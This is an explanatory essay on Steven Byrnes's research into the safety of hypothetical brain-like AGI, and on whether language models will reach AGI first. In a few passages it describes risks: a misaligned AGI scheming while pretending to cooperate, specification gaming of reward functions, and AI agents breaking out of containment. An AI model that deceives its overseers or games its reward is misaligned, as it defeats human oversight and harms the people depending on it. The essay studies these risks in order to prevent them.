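# Brain-like AGI safety: the case for preparing for an AI that is not a language model

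## What brain-like AGI means and who works on its safety

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical AI that would learn and make decisions by the same main principles as the human brain. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI as broadly competent as people. Nobody yet knows how to build a brain-like one. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works at the Astera Institute, a foundation in California, has been writing since 2019 about how to make such a system safe in case somebody builds it. A handful of other researchers work with him or on closely related problems. Most people in AI safety instead study language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. Byrnes believes that brains and language models learn in very different ways, and explaining the difference requires a little background in machine learning.

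### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers start with random numbers and train the network to predict text. Given "The capital of France is", the network assigns a probability to each possible next word. The training program then shifts each number slightly to make the actual next word more probable. After training on trillions of words, the network can continue almost any text roughly as a person might have. Developers then turn it into an assistant by training it further on examples of helpful answers and on people's ratings of its replies.

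Recent models also go through a stage of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns to act in ways that get it more of a numerical reward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) applies this to tasks whose answers a computer can check. For example, the model might write sixteen solutions to a maths problem. A program marks each final answer 1 for right or 0 for wrong, and the training program adjusts the network to make the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely. Programming tasks work the same way, with tests in place of the answer key. The model doesn't need to be shown a solution, but it does need to find one sometimes, and text prediction has usually taught it enough to do that.

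Developers normally freeze the network when training ends. The model can take notes and reread them, but the numbers inside it don't change, however many problems it works through for users. People, by contrast, keep changing in both what they know and what they want throughout their lives. Researchers use the term "continual learning" for this kind of lasting change in a system already in use.

### How a model-based agent learns

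MuZero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in 2019, comes from another tradition, model-based RL, in which the agent learns how its world works and uses that knowledge to plan. MuZero learned to play Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games without being given human games to copy or rules to plan with.

MuZero's designers supply a reward function, the rule that sets how good or bad each moment is. In Go, the reward is +1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 at every other moment. In an Atari game, it follows the score. MuZero has to learn nearly everything else by playing.

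One thing it learns is a world model. This part of the network takes a situation and a possible action, and outputs the situation that would follow and the reward that would come with it. (MuZero's version makes no attempt to picture the board or the screen. It tracks only what it needs for predicting rewards, values and good moves.) It also learns a value function, an estimate of the reward still to come. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at the following steps, the value of a situation is the average that the agent can expect, from there onward, of

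r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a number no greater than 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. MuZero uses 1 for board games and 0.997 for Atari. Reward and value are easy to confuse. Halfway through a game of Go the reward on every move is 0, and yet the value may already be 0.8, because positions like this one lead to a win nine times in ten.

MuZero plans each move in Go by running 800 simulations inside its world model, most of them on the sequences of moves that look best. It rarely follows a sequence to the end of the game, since the value function can estimate how good the last imagined position is. After the game, it trains on the record. This shifts the value function's estimates toward what actually happened and the network's suggested moves toward those the search favoured, so the next search starts with better suggestions and estimates. This is an actor-critic design, in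 which one part proposes actions and another learns to estimate how good they are.

Byrnes thinks the brain runs some form of model-based reinforcement learning (RL). For example, a man on the shore of a cold lake knows that jumping in would make him wet and therefore cold. He dislikes being cold, so he stays where he is. His decision involves a model, a reward and some planning. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2025) describes brain-like AGI as a variation on actor-critic model-based RL that nobody has invented yet. He argues that, for the purposes of alignment, it has somewhat more in common with the systems that played Atari games and Go in the 2010s than with the language models of the 2020s.

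Everything such an agent cares about traces back to its reward function. Byrnes illustrates this in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) with the game-playing program MuZero. If MuZero's reward function always returned 0, the program would make random moves forever and never develop a desire to win, let alone a desire for justice. Its value function would learn that every position is worth nothing, so its search would have no basis for choosing one sequence of moves over another.

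### What Byrnes means by AGI

People use the term "AGI" loosely. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that for him personally "we're there". Neither offered a definition or a test, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).

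Byrnes uses "AGI" to mean an AI that can work things out and get things done without human help, as people and societies do. To pass his test, an AI has to write a business plan, found the company and grow it over some years to $1 billion in annual revenue, with no human stepping in. He asks readers to imagine humans who could manage only narrow pieces of running a company and needed angels to keep returning to assign the next task and put the project back on track. Real people can run companies without such help, and AGI in his sense could too. He adds that charisma comes from the brain as much as algebra does, so a very high score on even a very hard exam doesn't go far toward showing that an AI is AGI.

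The business test is demanding and measures something that most benchmarks do not. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments whose goals the player has to discover, and 99.9% when software preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. These scores are strong evidence that it learns quickly in a new setting, but weaker evidence that it could keep a business running through years of lawsuits, staff quarrels and changes of plan. When Byrnes wrote in January 2026 that language models fell "comically short" of the business test, he was judging weaker models than Astra. He does not claim to know exactly where the line between AGI and not-AGI is, and he says he has never needed to know, because an AI that works as the brain does could by definition do whatever groups of humans can do.

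### What counts as brain-like

In this usage, an AI is brain-like if it uses the brain's main principles of learning and decision-making. Engineers might learn these principles from neuroscience or reinvent them independently.

Brain-like AGI is different from brain simulation, which would copy a particular person's brain, including its memories, into a computer neuron by neuron. A brain-like AGI would start out knowing next to nothing and learn from its own experience. Building one would also take much less understanding than the idea of simulation might suggest. Similarly, many programmers can write the code that trains an image classifier, though none can explain number by number how the finished classifier recognises a fish.

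Biological hardware is optional too. Real neurons communicate in brief electrical spikes, but a learning procedure can run on ordinary chips without them, just as long division works both on paper and in a calculator. To suggest that intelligence may not require control of a body, Byrnes mentions the Irish writer Christopher Nolan (1965–2009), who had lifelong quadriplegia and became an acclaimed author and poet. If some aspect of having a body turns out to matter for intelligence, programmers could give the AI a virtual body or a robot. The definition leaves open whether the system would be conscious. Byrnes says it would want things and try to get them in the everyday sense of those words. This is a claim about how it would plan and act, and his argument about danger requires only that claim.

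Engineers could also leave out whole parts of the brain. For example, the human brainstem contains wiring that contracts the right muscles in the right order for vomiting, which no AI company needs. Engineers could likewise leave out some human motives, and that choice matters much more.

### Why its motives could be unlike any person's

Evolution gave humans their reward function. It makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, and something in it makes most people care about others and about what others think of them. Byrnes calls these genetically specified sources of reward and aversion innate drives. A brain-like AGI would also have a reward function, but its programmers would write it, and the learning algorithm would work with whatever they wrote. AlphaZero, the game-playing program that preceded MuZero, becomes superb at chess when it is rewarded for winning, but the same algorithm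 would become superb at losing if it were rewarded for that instead.

So a system could think by the brain's methods without wanting any of the things humans have wanted most. Suppose its reward function counted only the money in a bank account. It might understand people very well, since that helps in making money, and still be indifferent to whether they lived or died. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous* (2025), Byrnes called that reward function obviously bad. He added that no obviously good one exists, and that many candidates look fine until somebody works through their consequences in detail.

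The technical alignment problem for brain-like AGI is to find the code, training environment and other design choices that would give an AGI the motives its programmers intend. Byrnes leaves the choice of motives open. The designers might want an AGI that cares about human welfare, one that does what its supervisor wants, or one that only wants to invent a better solar cell, and he counts the AGI as aligned if it has the intended motive. He defines safety separately, and calls an AGI safe if its behaviour causes no accident that its own designers would judge catastrophic. The reward function is the main tool, but nobody knows what to write in it. Byrnes also considers training environments and monitoring. He expects that without new techniques, a sufficiently capable system would end up callously indifferent to people and scheme against them, pretending to cooperate while pursuing other goals.

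### A threat model, not a proposal

None of this is a recommendation to build brain-like AGI. Byrnes compares his work to earthquake safety, where engineers make buildings safer because an earthquake may come even though they don't want one. He contrasts this with rocket safety, where engineers want the rocket to fly.

Byrnes's reasons for expecting brain-like AGI go back to his first writing on the subject. He holds that human intelligence comes mainly from a large and fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He believes that this algorithm differs from language models and is more powerful, and that nobody understands it today. He expects that somebody will eventually work it out from the brain or hit on something similar, and that this will lead to AGI. Byrnes (2026), in the December edition of *My AGI safety research*, restated this argument with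 only minor updates. The argument is about a technology that does not exist, and his view that language models will level off before AGI is, he says, a guess.

In Byrnes's scenario, researchers building model-based RL agents will at some point notice that their usual method of trying a reward function, seeing what goes wrong and trying another has become dangerous. They will then search the published literature for a reward function that works. Byrnes wants that literature to contain clear explanations and workable ideas by then.

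Byrnes worries that research on how brain-like AI works could help somebody build it sooner. On the podcast he said he would much prefer AGI to come later, and he declined to spell out what he thinks language models lack. He reasoned that airing his ideas would be pointless if he is wrong and might help the wrong people if he is right. He concentrates on the parts of the brain that bear on motives such as compassion, which he considers important for alignment but not particularly important for building an AGI. He also grants that if nobody solves the technical problem, one could reasonably conclude that nobody should make these systems.

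### From hobby blog to research programme

Byrnes has a doctorate in physics from the University of California, Berkeley, and worked as a physicist in academia and industry, according to the Foresight Institute's profile *People / Steven Byrnes*. He took up AGI safety as a hobby around 2018 or 2019 and soon focused on what would follow if future AI worked the way the brain does. He taught himself neuroscience to study this question, and a grant let him work on it full time from about 2021.

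The main statement of his views is *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of 15 blog posts for readers with no background. The first post sets out the problem, the next six cover neuroscience, and the last eight apply it to AI. AI safety researcher Beth Barnes and a donor lottery at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, paid for the first version. In a donor lottery, people pool their donations and a randomly drawn winner chooses where all the money goes. Since August 2022, the funding has come from Astera and its founder, the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb.

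For about the next two years, Byrnes mainly studied the neuroscience of human social instincts, the innate drives concerned with other people. He published a rough account of how they might work at the end of 2024 and spent 2025 trying to apply it to the alignment problem. That went much more slowly, and he compared it to wading through waist-deep mud. He observed that neuroscience has a great deal of experimental data and a guarantee that an answer exists, while research on aligning a machine that nobody has built has little data and no such guarantee.

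Some readers wanted to cite the series but could not or would not put blog posts in a bibliography, and a couple had printed it all out. So in 2025 Ash Dorsey helped Byrnes turn it into a 200-page preprint. Byrnes substantially revised the text in January 2026, sharpening the definition of alignment and adding the design of reward functions to the research programmes he recommends. Later revisions have brought the preprint to 225 pages.

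Byrnes does most of this work by reading and writing independently, but he credits several people with shaping it. His coworker Seth Herd caught a critical mistake in a 2025 draft about social drives, so Byrnes rethought and rewrote the whole piece. Sharmake Farah's sceptical questions in comment threads prompted another post. Byrnes also thanks the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, Jeremy Gillen, Charlie Steiner, Linda Linsefors, Justis Mills and Simon Skade for offering ideas and challenging his drafts.

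## Why choose a neglected scenario

Most of the field works on language models. Byrnes gives two reasons for not doing so, which he calls his diplomatic and undiplomatic answers in the 2025 edition of *My AGI safety research*.

His diplomatic answer is that AGI in his sense doesn't exist yet, so nobody knows for sure what kind of algorithm will get there. Safety researchers should therefore hedge by having different people plan for different kinds of AI, and he thinks work on the brain-like kind has far fewer people and far less money. His blunter answer is a guess that language models will level off before they reach AGI, becoming ever more impressive tools but remaining unable to run the world by themselves. He conceded at the end of 2025 that they hadn't levelled off yet.

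Someone can expect language models to lead to AGI and still see a reason to prepare for another kind of AI. Suppose they are 95% sure about language models. If hardly anyone is preparing for the remaining 5%, an extra researcher might do more good there than by joining the hundreds working on language model safety. Greater doubt about language models would strengthen the case by raising the 5%.

The diplomatic answer needs a reason to put the chance of brain-like AGI at 5% rather than one in a million, because people can imagine any number of AI designs and can't prepare for all of them. The reason is that human brains already start companies and do science, so at least one algorithm of this kind works.

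### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, often compare problems on three criteria. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Tractability is how much progress a given percentage increase in effort would bring. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem gets already, which determines how large a percentage one more person adds. Multiplying the three gives the value of that person:

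(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share solved ÷ % increase in effort) × (% increase in effort ÷ extra person)

When importance, tractability and neglectedness are multiplied together, the middle terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra person. If a problem may never arise, its importance must also be multiplied by the probability that it will. Brain-like AGI safety does well on neglectedness, but its importance depends on a disputed forecast, and tractability is the weakest part of the case.

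### How many people work on each

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is a rough census of the field, measured in full-time equivalents. It estimates that more than 500 people work, "in some sense", on iterative alignment, which means adjusting a language model by optimising its output. Most of them are on post-training teams at the big AI companies. The review estimates that 1 to 5 people work on brain-like AGI safety.

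Arb Research also gives each line of work a theory of change, a short account of how it is supposed to help. For brain-like AGI safety, the plan is to learn how the brain's circuits for social and moral instincts work, then adapt parts of them for AGI, probably along with components not based on biology. Humans are the only available case where a reward function and a lifetime of experience have produced human values. If researchers understood how that happened, they might be able to predict what values a different reward function and training history would produce in a machine.

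These counts are rough. The compilers spent about two hours on each entry and say they specialize in almost none of the material. Post-training teams also work on making products more useful, so perhaps only a fraction of the 500 do safety research. But the 500 leaves out several other groups that study language models, including 50 to 100 people who try to break a model's internal activity down into separate concepts. The count for brain-like AGI is also rough, because its entry lists work by Seth Herd and by Eli Sennesh and Maxwell Ramstead as well as Byrnes, and four people in a neighbouring category study how human learning might inform AI. Still, if 100 people work on language models and 5 on brain-like AGI, the ratio is 20 to 1.

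### What one more person is worth

This calculation is illustrative, and its numbers are assumptions. Suppose AGI will be either brain-like, with probability p, or a language model, with probability 1 − p. Suppose also that the stakes and difficulty are the same in both cases and that returns are logarithmic, so every doubling of the staff brings the same benefit. Going from 5 people to 10 then helps as much as going from 500 to 1,000. The expected benefit of having n people work on brain-like AGI safety is proportional to p × ln n. The slope of this function is p/n, so one more person adds a benefit roughly proportional to p/n.

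With 5 people on brain-like AGI and 500 on language models, the newcomer does more good on brain-like AGI if

p/5 > (1 − p)/500

which holds whenever p is above 5/505, or about 1%. For the reader who gives brain-like AGI a 5% chance, the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.0019, so the neglected scenario wins by a factor of about five.

Some of the work on language models may also help with brain-like AGI. If 2% of it carries over, the 500 people count as 10 more on the brain-like side, so n is 15 and the threshold rises to about 3%. If 20% carries over, n is 105, and a fifth of the newcomer's own work would also help with brain-like AGI if they joined the language-model group. The threshold then rises to about 21%. The true percentage is uncertain, and the conclusion is very sensitive to it.

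Even when the calculation favours work on brain-like AGI, it supports moving only a modest number of people. With a 5% chance of brain-like AGI and no carry-over, the best split of 505 people would put about 25 on brain-like AGI and 480 on language models. Each person who joins makes the area less neglected, and the advantage of adding another is gone at about 25.

### Where the calculation can fail

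The assumption of equal difficulty is doubtful. If doubling the staff achieves only a tenth as much for brain-like AGI as for language models, the threshold rises from 1% to 9%, or to about 23% if 2% of the language-model work carries over. If the safety problem for brain-like AGI has no solution, extra people can do little more than show that.

Since at least 2022, Byrnes has had two broad plans for making brain-like AGI safe. One is to shape the AGI's desires directly, and the other is to give it a reward function inspired by human social instincts. At the end of 2025, he wrote in *My AGI safety research* that both plans had severe problems, that these might be unsolvable, and that he had no better ideas. His goal for 2026 was to make progress toward either a solution or a proof that none exists.

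How much a new researcher can contribute also depends on when brain-like AGI arrives. If somebody builds it next year, a sixth researcher will hardly have started. If it takes forty years, later researchers will know far more about the design and could probably do most of the work better. Someone who joins now does the most good if it arrives late enough for them to finish something but too soon for others to catch up.

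The probability p is also easy to overestimate. It is the chance that brain-like AGI arrives while people still need to solve its safety problem themselves, which may be much lower than the chance that somebody will ever build it. If language models reach AGI first and that goes catastrophically wrong, there may be nobody left to use the research. If it goes well, the new AI could do the research much faster than five people can, or help governments prevent anyone from building a dangerous successor. If someone thinks brain-like AGI is 80% likely to exist one day, but sees a 95% chance that language models will lead to one of these outcomes first, their p is at most 5%.

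Finally, the calculation assumes that more effort helps. Byrnes says that practically everyone working on safe AGI thinks many of the others have projects that would make things worse if they succeeded. He thinks this about many people in the field and says they probably think it about him. The December 2026 edition of *My AGI safety research* opens with a joke in which an intervention that would reliably reduce AI risk is a mythical animal. Byrnes's worry about speeding up brain-like AGI is more serious in a tiny field, because one careless publication could add a lot to what the field has made public.

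### An empty slot in the source code

A solution also has to reach the people who need it. Byrnes is preparing for a scenario in which developers have a slot in their source code labelled "reward function" and don't know how to fill it. At first, they can rely on trial and error: if a weak system finds a way to get reward that nobody intended, a failure known as specification gaming, they can turn it off and try again. With a more capable system, they may not get another chance after the first serious mistake, so they search the literature for a reward function.

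The literature can help only if developers notice the danger in time, look for relevant work, and find something that suits the system they have built. A reward function meant for one design could fail in another, though a clear account of why certain reward functions go wrong would probably be useful for a wider range of designs. Byrnes calls his work a very important piece of the puzzle and adds that many unrelated things could go wrong too.

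Byrnes argued in a 2025 post that profit-maximising companies may never face immediate economic pressure to do the most important kind of alignment research, because they can make money from a system with bad motives while it is still weak enough to control. If he is wrong, companies could hire hundreds of well-paid people to study the problem once brain-like AI starts to work, and early research would matter less.

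When he started writing on the subject, there was very little literature. At the end of 2025 he published a call for others to join in, with a "starter pack" on designing reward functions. It has a glossary of terms that he says he made up or began using that year. For 2026, he planned to write pseudocode for reward functions and training environments, and to work out which parts people could test in advance. He has also written directly for the likely users. When Rich Sutton and David Silver, two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, wrote the book chapter "The Era of Experience", he replied with a beginner-friendly post arguing that their approach had an unsolved alignment problem.

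### AE Studio's neglected approaches

AE Studio, a software consultancy, has built a research programme on similar reasoning. Berg (2023) set out the plan in *The 'Neglected Approaches' Approach*, and Byrnes commented on drafts. The company, which then had about 150 staff, had already used its profits to enter the field of brain–computer interfaces, although many people had told it that it didn't belong there. It proposed to do the same in alignment. The post's premise is that researchers have explored only a small part of a vast range of plausible ideas, and that the popular ones may be the best only among similar ideas. Its ten suggestions include reverse-engineering the brain's capacity for empathy and altruism, using brain recordings as a training signal for AI, and lobbying governments to fund alignment research.

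A footnote gives the arithmetic. If there are 100 neglected approaches and each has an independent 1% chance of proving crucial, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

and with 1,000 approaches it is over 99%. The 1% is an assumption, and so is the independence. Many approaches could fail together for a shared reason, such as AGI arriving too soon. Somebody also has to try them all. The website of the 2025 review has an entry on the programme, Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, which puts its staff at 15.

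According to Shallow Review, AE Studio looks especially for methods with a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance developers give up to make an AI safer, so a negative one would make the AI both safer and more capable. AE Studio's published work includes two papers on language models and a training method meant to make a model represent others more like it represents itself. The company therefore shares Byrnes's interest in neglected ideas but not his bet on a particular kind of AI.

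In spring 2024 AE Studio also asked researchers how they saw the field. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on about 125 alignment researchers. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers the same group and about 250 people from the wider effective altruism movement. The company recruited nearly all of them through posts on two internet forums and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. Participants rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

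The alignment researchers surveyed generally did not think that current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI, or that it covered the range of plausible approaches well. AE Studio reports on its website that fewer than one in ten expected today's methods to succeed in time, and it calls the respondents "top alignment researchers". That description is generous, because they were volunteers and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more, although 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

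The same researchers were most enthusiastic about testing models for dangerous behaviour and studying their internal workings, both of which were already popular. They were least enthusiastic about theoretical work, which AE Studio thinks would include most neglected approaches. The company takes this as a sign that researchers prefer work with quick, measurable and prestigious results. The researchers may also have judged theoretical work less likely to succeed, in which case its neglect is partly justified.

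Asked in the survey what the field was neglecting, some respondents named brain-like AGI in their written answers and described it as accessible to promising newcomers and potentially high-impact. AE Studio had a language model summarise the written answers and published its own four main takeaways, one of which mentions brain-like AGI. This is evidence that researchers besides Byrnes considered the topic neglected in 2024, but it doesn't show how many did.

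## Will language models become AGI first?

In April 2023 Byrnes wrote a post from the viewpoint of an "LLM-plateau-ist", someone who expects large language models (LLMs) to level off before they can transform the world. In June 2026 he added a note saying that he basically stood by the post but regretted the word "plateau". He compared language models to chess engines. The 2026 version of Stockfish crushes the 2024 version, which crushes the 2023 version, and chess engines still aren't going to take over the world. Language models might likewise keep getting better at some things while always staying bad at others that matter more. Byrnes thinks "plateau" is arguably still right in the sense that a chess engine would level off at 50% on an exam that was half chess puzzles and half sports trivia.

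The change makes his forecast harder to test. Rising benchmark scores would have counted against the 2023 wording, but they count against the new one only if the benchmark measures an ability he thinks language models lack. Byrnes wrote, in a comment on his July 2026 post *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, that humans can do a kind of "figuring things out", especially over long periods, that language models can't do, "not now and not ever". He admits that this is tricky to turn into predictions. He is confident that language models won't wipe out humanity, invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonise the galaxy. He would also bet that they won't take over the world in some less impressive way, but he isn't sure.

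He uses "language model" to mean one with as much RLVR as developers care to add. He has never published a full case for his view and doesn't plan to, so his reasons are scattered over several posts and comment threads. He still ranked the brain's learning algorithm above language models in the 4 December 2026 edition of *My AGI safety research*, two weeks after the announcement that a language model had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

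### Learning without a teacher

People can develop whole sciences with nobody to imitate. Byrnes estimates that mathematicians took about 200 years to get from no number theory to the Langlands program, a set of conjectures linking number theory to other parts of mathematics. They had no finished version to copy and no software to check their proofs. AlphaZero did something comparable in a much narrower domain, surpassing centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in training runs of 72 hours. Language models, by contrast, learn from what people have already worked out, and RL then adjusts the result.

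Byrnes argues in the July post that the adjustment is small. A model learns something from every word of text it tries to predict, whereas a long attempt at a maths problem may yield only a single right-or-wrong mark. An hour of computing therefore provides orders of magnitude less information in RL than in text prediction.

A small adjustment can still make a big difference to what the model achieves. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row, and the model has a 10% chance of getting each one right. It will solve the problem with probability 0.1²⁰, or one in 100 billion billion. If RL raises the chance per step to 95%, the model succeeds 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. Byrnes used this example to question an Nvidia paper's conclusion that enough RL can produce solutions entirely absent from the original model. In his example, RL enables the model to solve a problem it had almost no chance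 of solving before, without teaching it any new ideas.

Several readers objected that some information matters far more than the rest. A model's general habits of reasoning might take very little information to specify and still determine most of what it can do. Companies also use perhaps 20% of their training compute for RL, which would make little sense if more text prediction were a better use of it. Byrnes agreed that RL makes models much better at things companies care about, and he changed a heading about RL's contribution to "capabilities" to refer to information instead. His argument is good evidence about where today's models got their knowledge, but weak evidence that more RL could never take them much further.

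### Can notes replace learning?

Byrnes's most detailed argument, published in March 2026 as *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, is about continual learning. He imagines a program that learns the video game Breakout over a million rounds, starting from random play. A second network watches all of this and learns to predict what the program will do, and then developers freeze that network. The program improved by changing the numbers inside it, which the frozen network can't do. To imitate a program that is still learning, the frozen network would have to reproduce the effect of millions of updates using only the temporary activity inside it while it runs, which Byrnes considers impossible.

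Byrnes doubts that language models can master a new subject by writing notes for themselves. In his thought experiment, developers train a model on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then put several linear algebra textbooks into its context window, the text it can consult while it works. The test is whether the model can answer tricky questions that the books don't cover and develop the subject further. A person could do this in weeks or months, because each idea she absorbed would change how she read the next page. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail because the numbers inside it never change, so it would read every page, including its own notes, with the same understanding it had at the start.

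The technical reason is a limit on consecutive steps. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer can build only on the results of the layers below it. With L layers, the model gets at most L consecutive steps of thought before it has to produce the next word. It can then read that word back in at the bottom of the stack, so writing T words allows up to T × L steps in total, but the result of each pass has to be reduced to a single word. Byrnes thinks that nobody could explain eigenvectors within L steps to a reader who has never heard of a matrix, however good the textbook, and that taking notes wouldn't help because the notes would just be more text to read.

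One commenter accepted that current models would fail the test but thought a model might soon pass it. RL could train the model to write explanations suited to how it processes text, detect when one wasn't working and try another. This might be messy and inefficient, but so was the human invention of linear algebra. The commenter also doubted that automating AI research would take so much new learning, since models already have the relevant knowledge. Another reader pointed out that the limit comes from the architecture and has little to do with imitation, so it would apply to a frozen network however it was trained. A network with a different kind of memory might not have this limit.

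Byrnes said in the discussion that nobody had run the linear algebra experiment. He suggested an easier one after a reader cited a paper about a network that had trained on records of another program's learning and then seemed able to learn by itself. Byrnes proposed cutting off the records before the other program reached its best play, to see whether the imitator would go on to beat every score it had seen. Otherwise, it might only have picked up a good strategy, as someone might by watching a friend work out how to beat a difficult opponent. The reader admitted misreading a graph that seemed to answer this, but still thought the paper's results on unfamiliar tasks might show real learning.

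Even if frozen networks have this limit, developers can still change their weights, the adjustable numbers inside them. In February 2026 the company Sakana AI presented a method in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of changes to a language model's weights. Byrnes called such ideas cool but didn't count them as real continual learning. He believes that no closed system of language models could come up with useful new concepts and get them into its own weights. That claim is far stronger than the one about imitation, and he has offered much less argument for it. When a reader challenged it by citing a recent success in automated mathematics, he left the discussion, saying that time would tell.

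Developers would need to turn a model's daily work into useful training examples, and to train on those without damaging what the model already knows. These are serious problems, but they look like engineering problems. One commenter had long argued, like Byrnes, that a model can't learn enough without changing its weights. They reported that this view had made their predictions worse, and they now leaned towards betting that small modifications would be enough.

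### A brain in a box in a basement

If language models don't become AGI, Byrnes expects another kind of AI to do so suddenly. In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), subtitled "Brain in a box in a basement", he describes a small team that finds the brain's learning algorithm, or something similar, and goes from a system nobody takes seriously to superintelligence in perhaps 0 to 2 years. ("Foom" is slang for a very fast jump in AI ability.) The superintelligence could learn whatever it needed far faster and more deeply than any person, though it wouldn't know everything yet.

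Byrnes thinks the team could do this with modest computing power. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and learns a language without reading trillions of words, which suggests that a much more efficient algorithm than today's is possible. He also expects the change to be sudden. Language models became useful long before reaching AGI because they learn so much from human writing, but a system that had to work everything out for itself would seem unimpressive until its algorithm was nearly right. He guesses that getting from the first impressive version to a superhuman one would then take only 0 to 30 person-years of work.

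AlphaZero and the example of the brain are almost the only support for this guess. A commenter on the July 2026 post objected that Go has many features that most fields lack, and so expected progress elsewhere to be much slower at first. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself and learn each result immediately, but a program can't practice founding companies that way. Byrnes replied that he had used AlphaZero only to show how much knowledge RL can build, and referred the commenter to *Foom & Doom 1* for his views on speed. It is also quite possible that early brain-like systems would be mediocre but profitable at something. Large companies would then notice them and start developing them too, which would make the jump less sudden and less local.

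Aaronson, a computer scientist, recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that twenty years ago his field thought it wildly implausible that a superintelligence would emerge from some hacker's basement without warning. Computer scientists expected to see AI agents break out of containment and solve famous mathematical problems first. Aaronson thinks those warnings have now come. But they came from language models, and if Byrnes is right about the basement, they may be of little help in predicting when a different technology will start to work.

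Asked in June 2026 when that might be, he said probably in 5 to 25 years, but possibly sooner or later. He bases this loosely on historical analogies and assumes that AI research will continue more or less as usual. He thinks language models are and always will be worse than people at the research needed to invent a new AI paradigm, a basic approach as different from today's as language models are from AlphaZero. He expects them to help in the way that GitHub, a code-sharing website, does. His dates depend heavily on this assumption, and the events of late 2026 have cast doubt on it.

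### The case for language models

The commenter who had asked Byrnes about this said that hardly anyone expects text prediction alone to reach AGI. The commenter thought the obvious path was to train a model that has learned from text in a huge variety of RL environments, including ones that require long stretches of conceptual reasoning. RL might then grow from about 20% of the training compute to 80% or 95%, and the hard part, in the commenter's view, would be building enough good environments. Byrnes replied that he already counted this as language model progress and still didn't expect it to produce an AI that could take over the world. He named the researchers Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and Melanie Mitchell and the critic Gary Marcus as fellow sceptics, calling them his "strange bedfellows".

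Someone else in the thread basically agreed with Byrnes about the models of 2026, but thought the companies could follow a fairly smooth path from those models to dangerous AGI within several years. *My research agenda and work*, a plan for alignment research, describes how this might happen, with developers adding systems for continuous learning and for executive function, the ability to manage one's own goals and attention. The plan treats this as the most likely route to an AI that could take control, though it allows that a brain-like AI built by a small team could get there first.

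In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that people shouldn't be reassured by the possibility that AGI needs a new idea. He says AI companies are content to scale up what they have because it is working. If it stopped working, they could all move their money and researchers to finding a replacement, and they would probably find one if it exists. Byrnes has never found the need for a new paradigm reassuring, so much of this argument doesn't apply to him. But it does make the later part of his 5-to-25-year range less likely, and it makes a large company more likely to be the inventor.

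Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that in October 2025 many people in the industry expected AI agents to stay unreliable until somebody solved continual learning or made another major advance. Two months later, tens of thousands of programmers were handing whole projects to Claude Opus 4.5. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made progress on continual learning. More computing power, data and RL had made each step reliable enough for long chains of steps to work. This doesn't prove that the same will happen with the abilities on Byrnes's list, but it is a reason to doubt that models must learn continually to do the job.

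### The evidence of late 2026

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that models from Anthropic, where he works, had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson (2026) put the proof at 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step (*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). According to Linford (2026), volunteers certified the proof of the original hypothesis within a day (*Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude*). Mathematicians had been trying to prove the original hypothesis since 1859, so language models can do more than rearrange familiar exercises.

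Byrnes's claim is about new concepts, which the Riemann proof tests less directly. He wrote in July that mathematicians who study AI-made results learn something new only in the way one learns a stranger's name, because the results fit into frameworks they already have. He was thinking mainly of one result, on the unit distance conjecture in geometry, and the Riemann proof is a much better test. He can keep his claim if experts can follow the proof's main ideas with the concepts they already have, but he should probably give it up if they need years to absorb concepts that Claude invented.

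He also replies that models can use Lean to check for certain whether a proof is correct, which the people who built mathematics could not do. Alpöge also guided the approach to the proof until, in his words, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that in recent AI discoveries generally, human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

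That generalisation already had an important exception. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of a new algorithm on 16 October with no human input. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of short logical conditions. Many results in computer science had rested on the assumption that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with n, and the algorithm shows that it doesn't.

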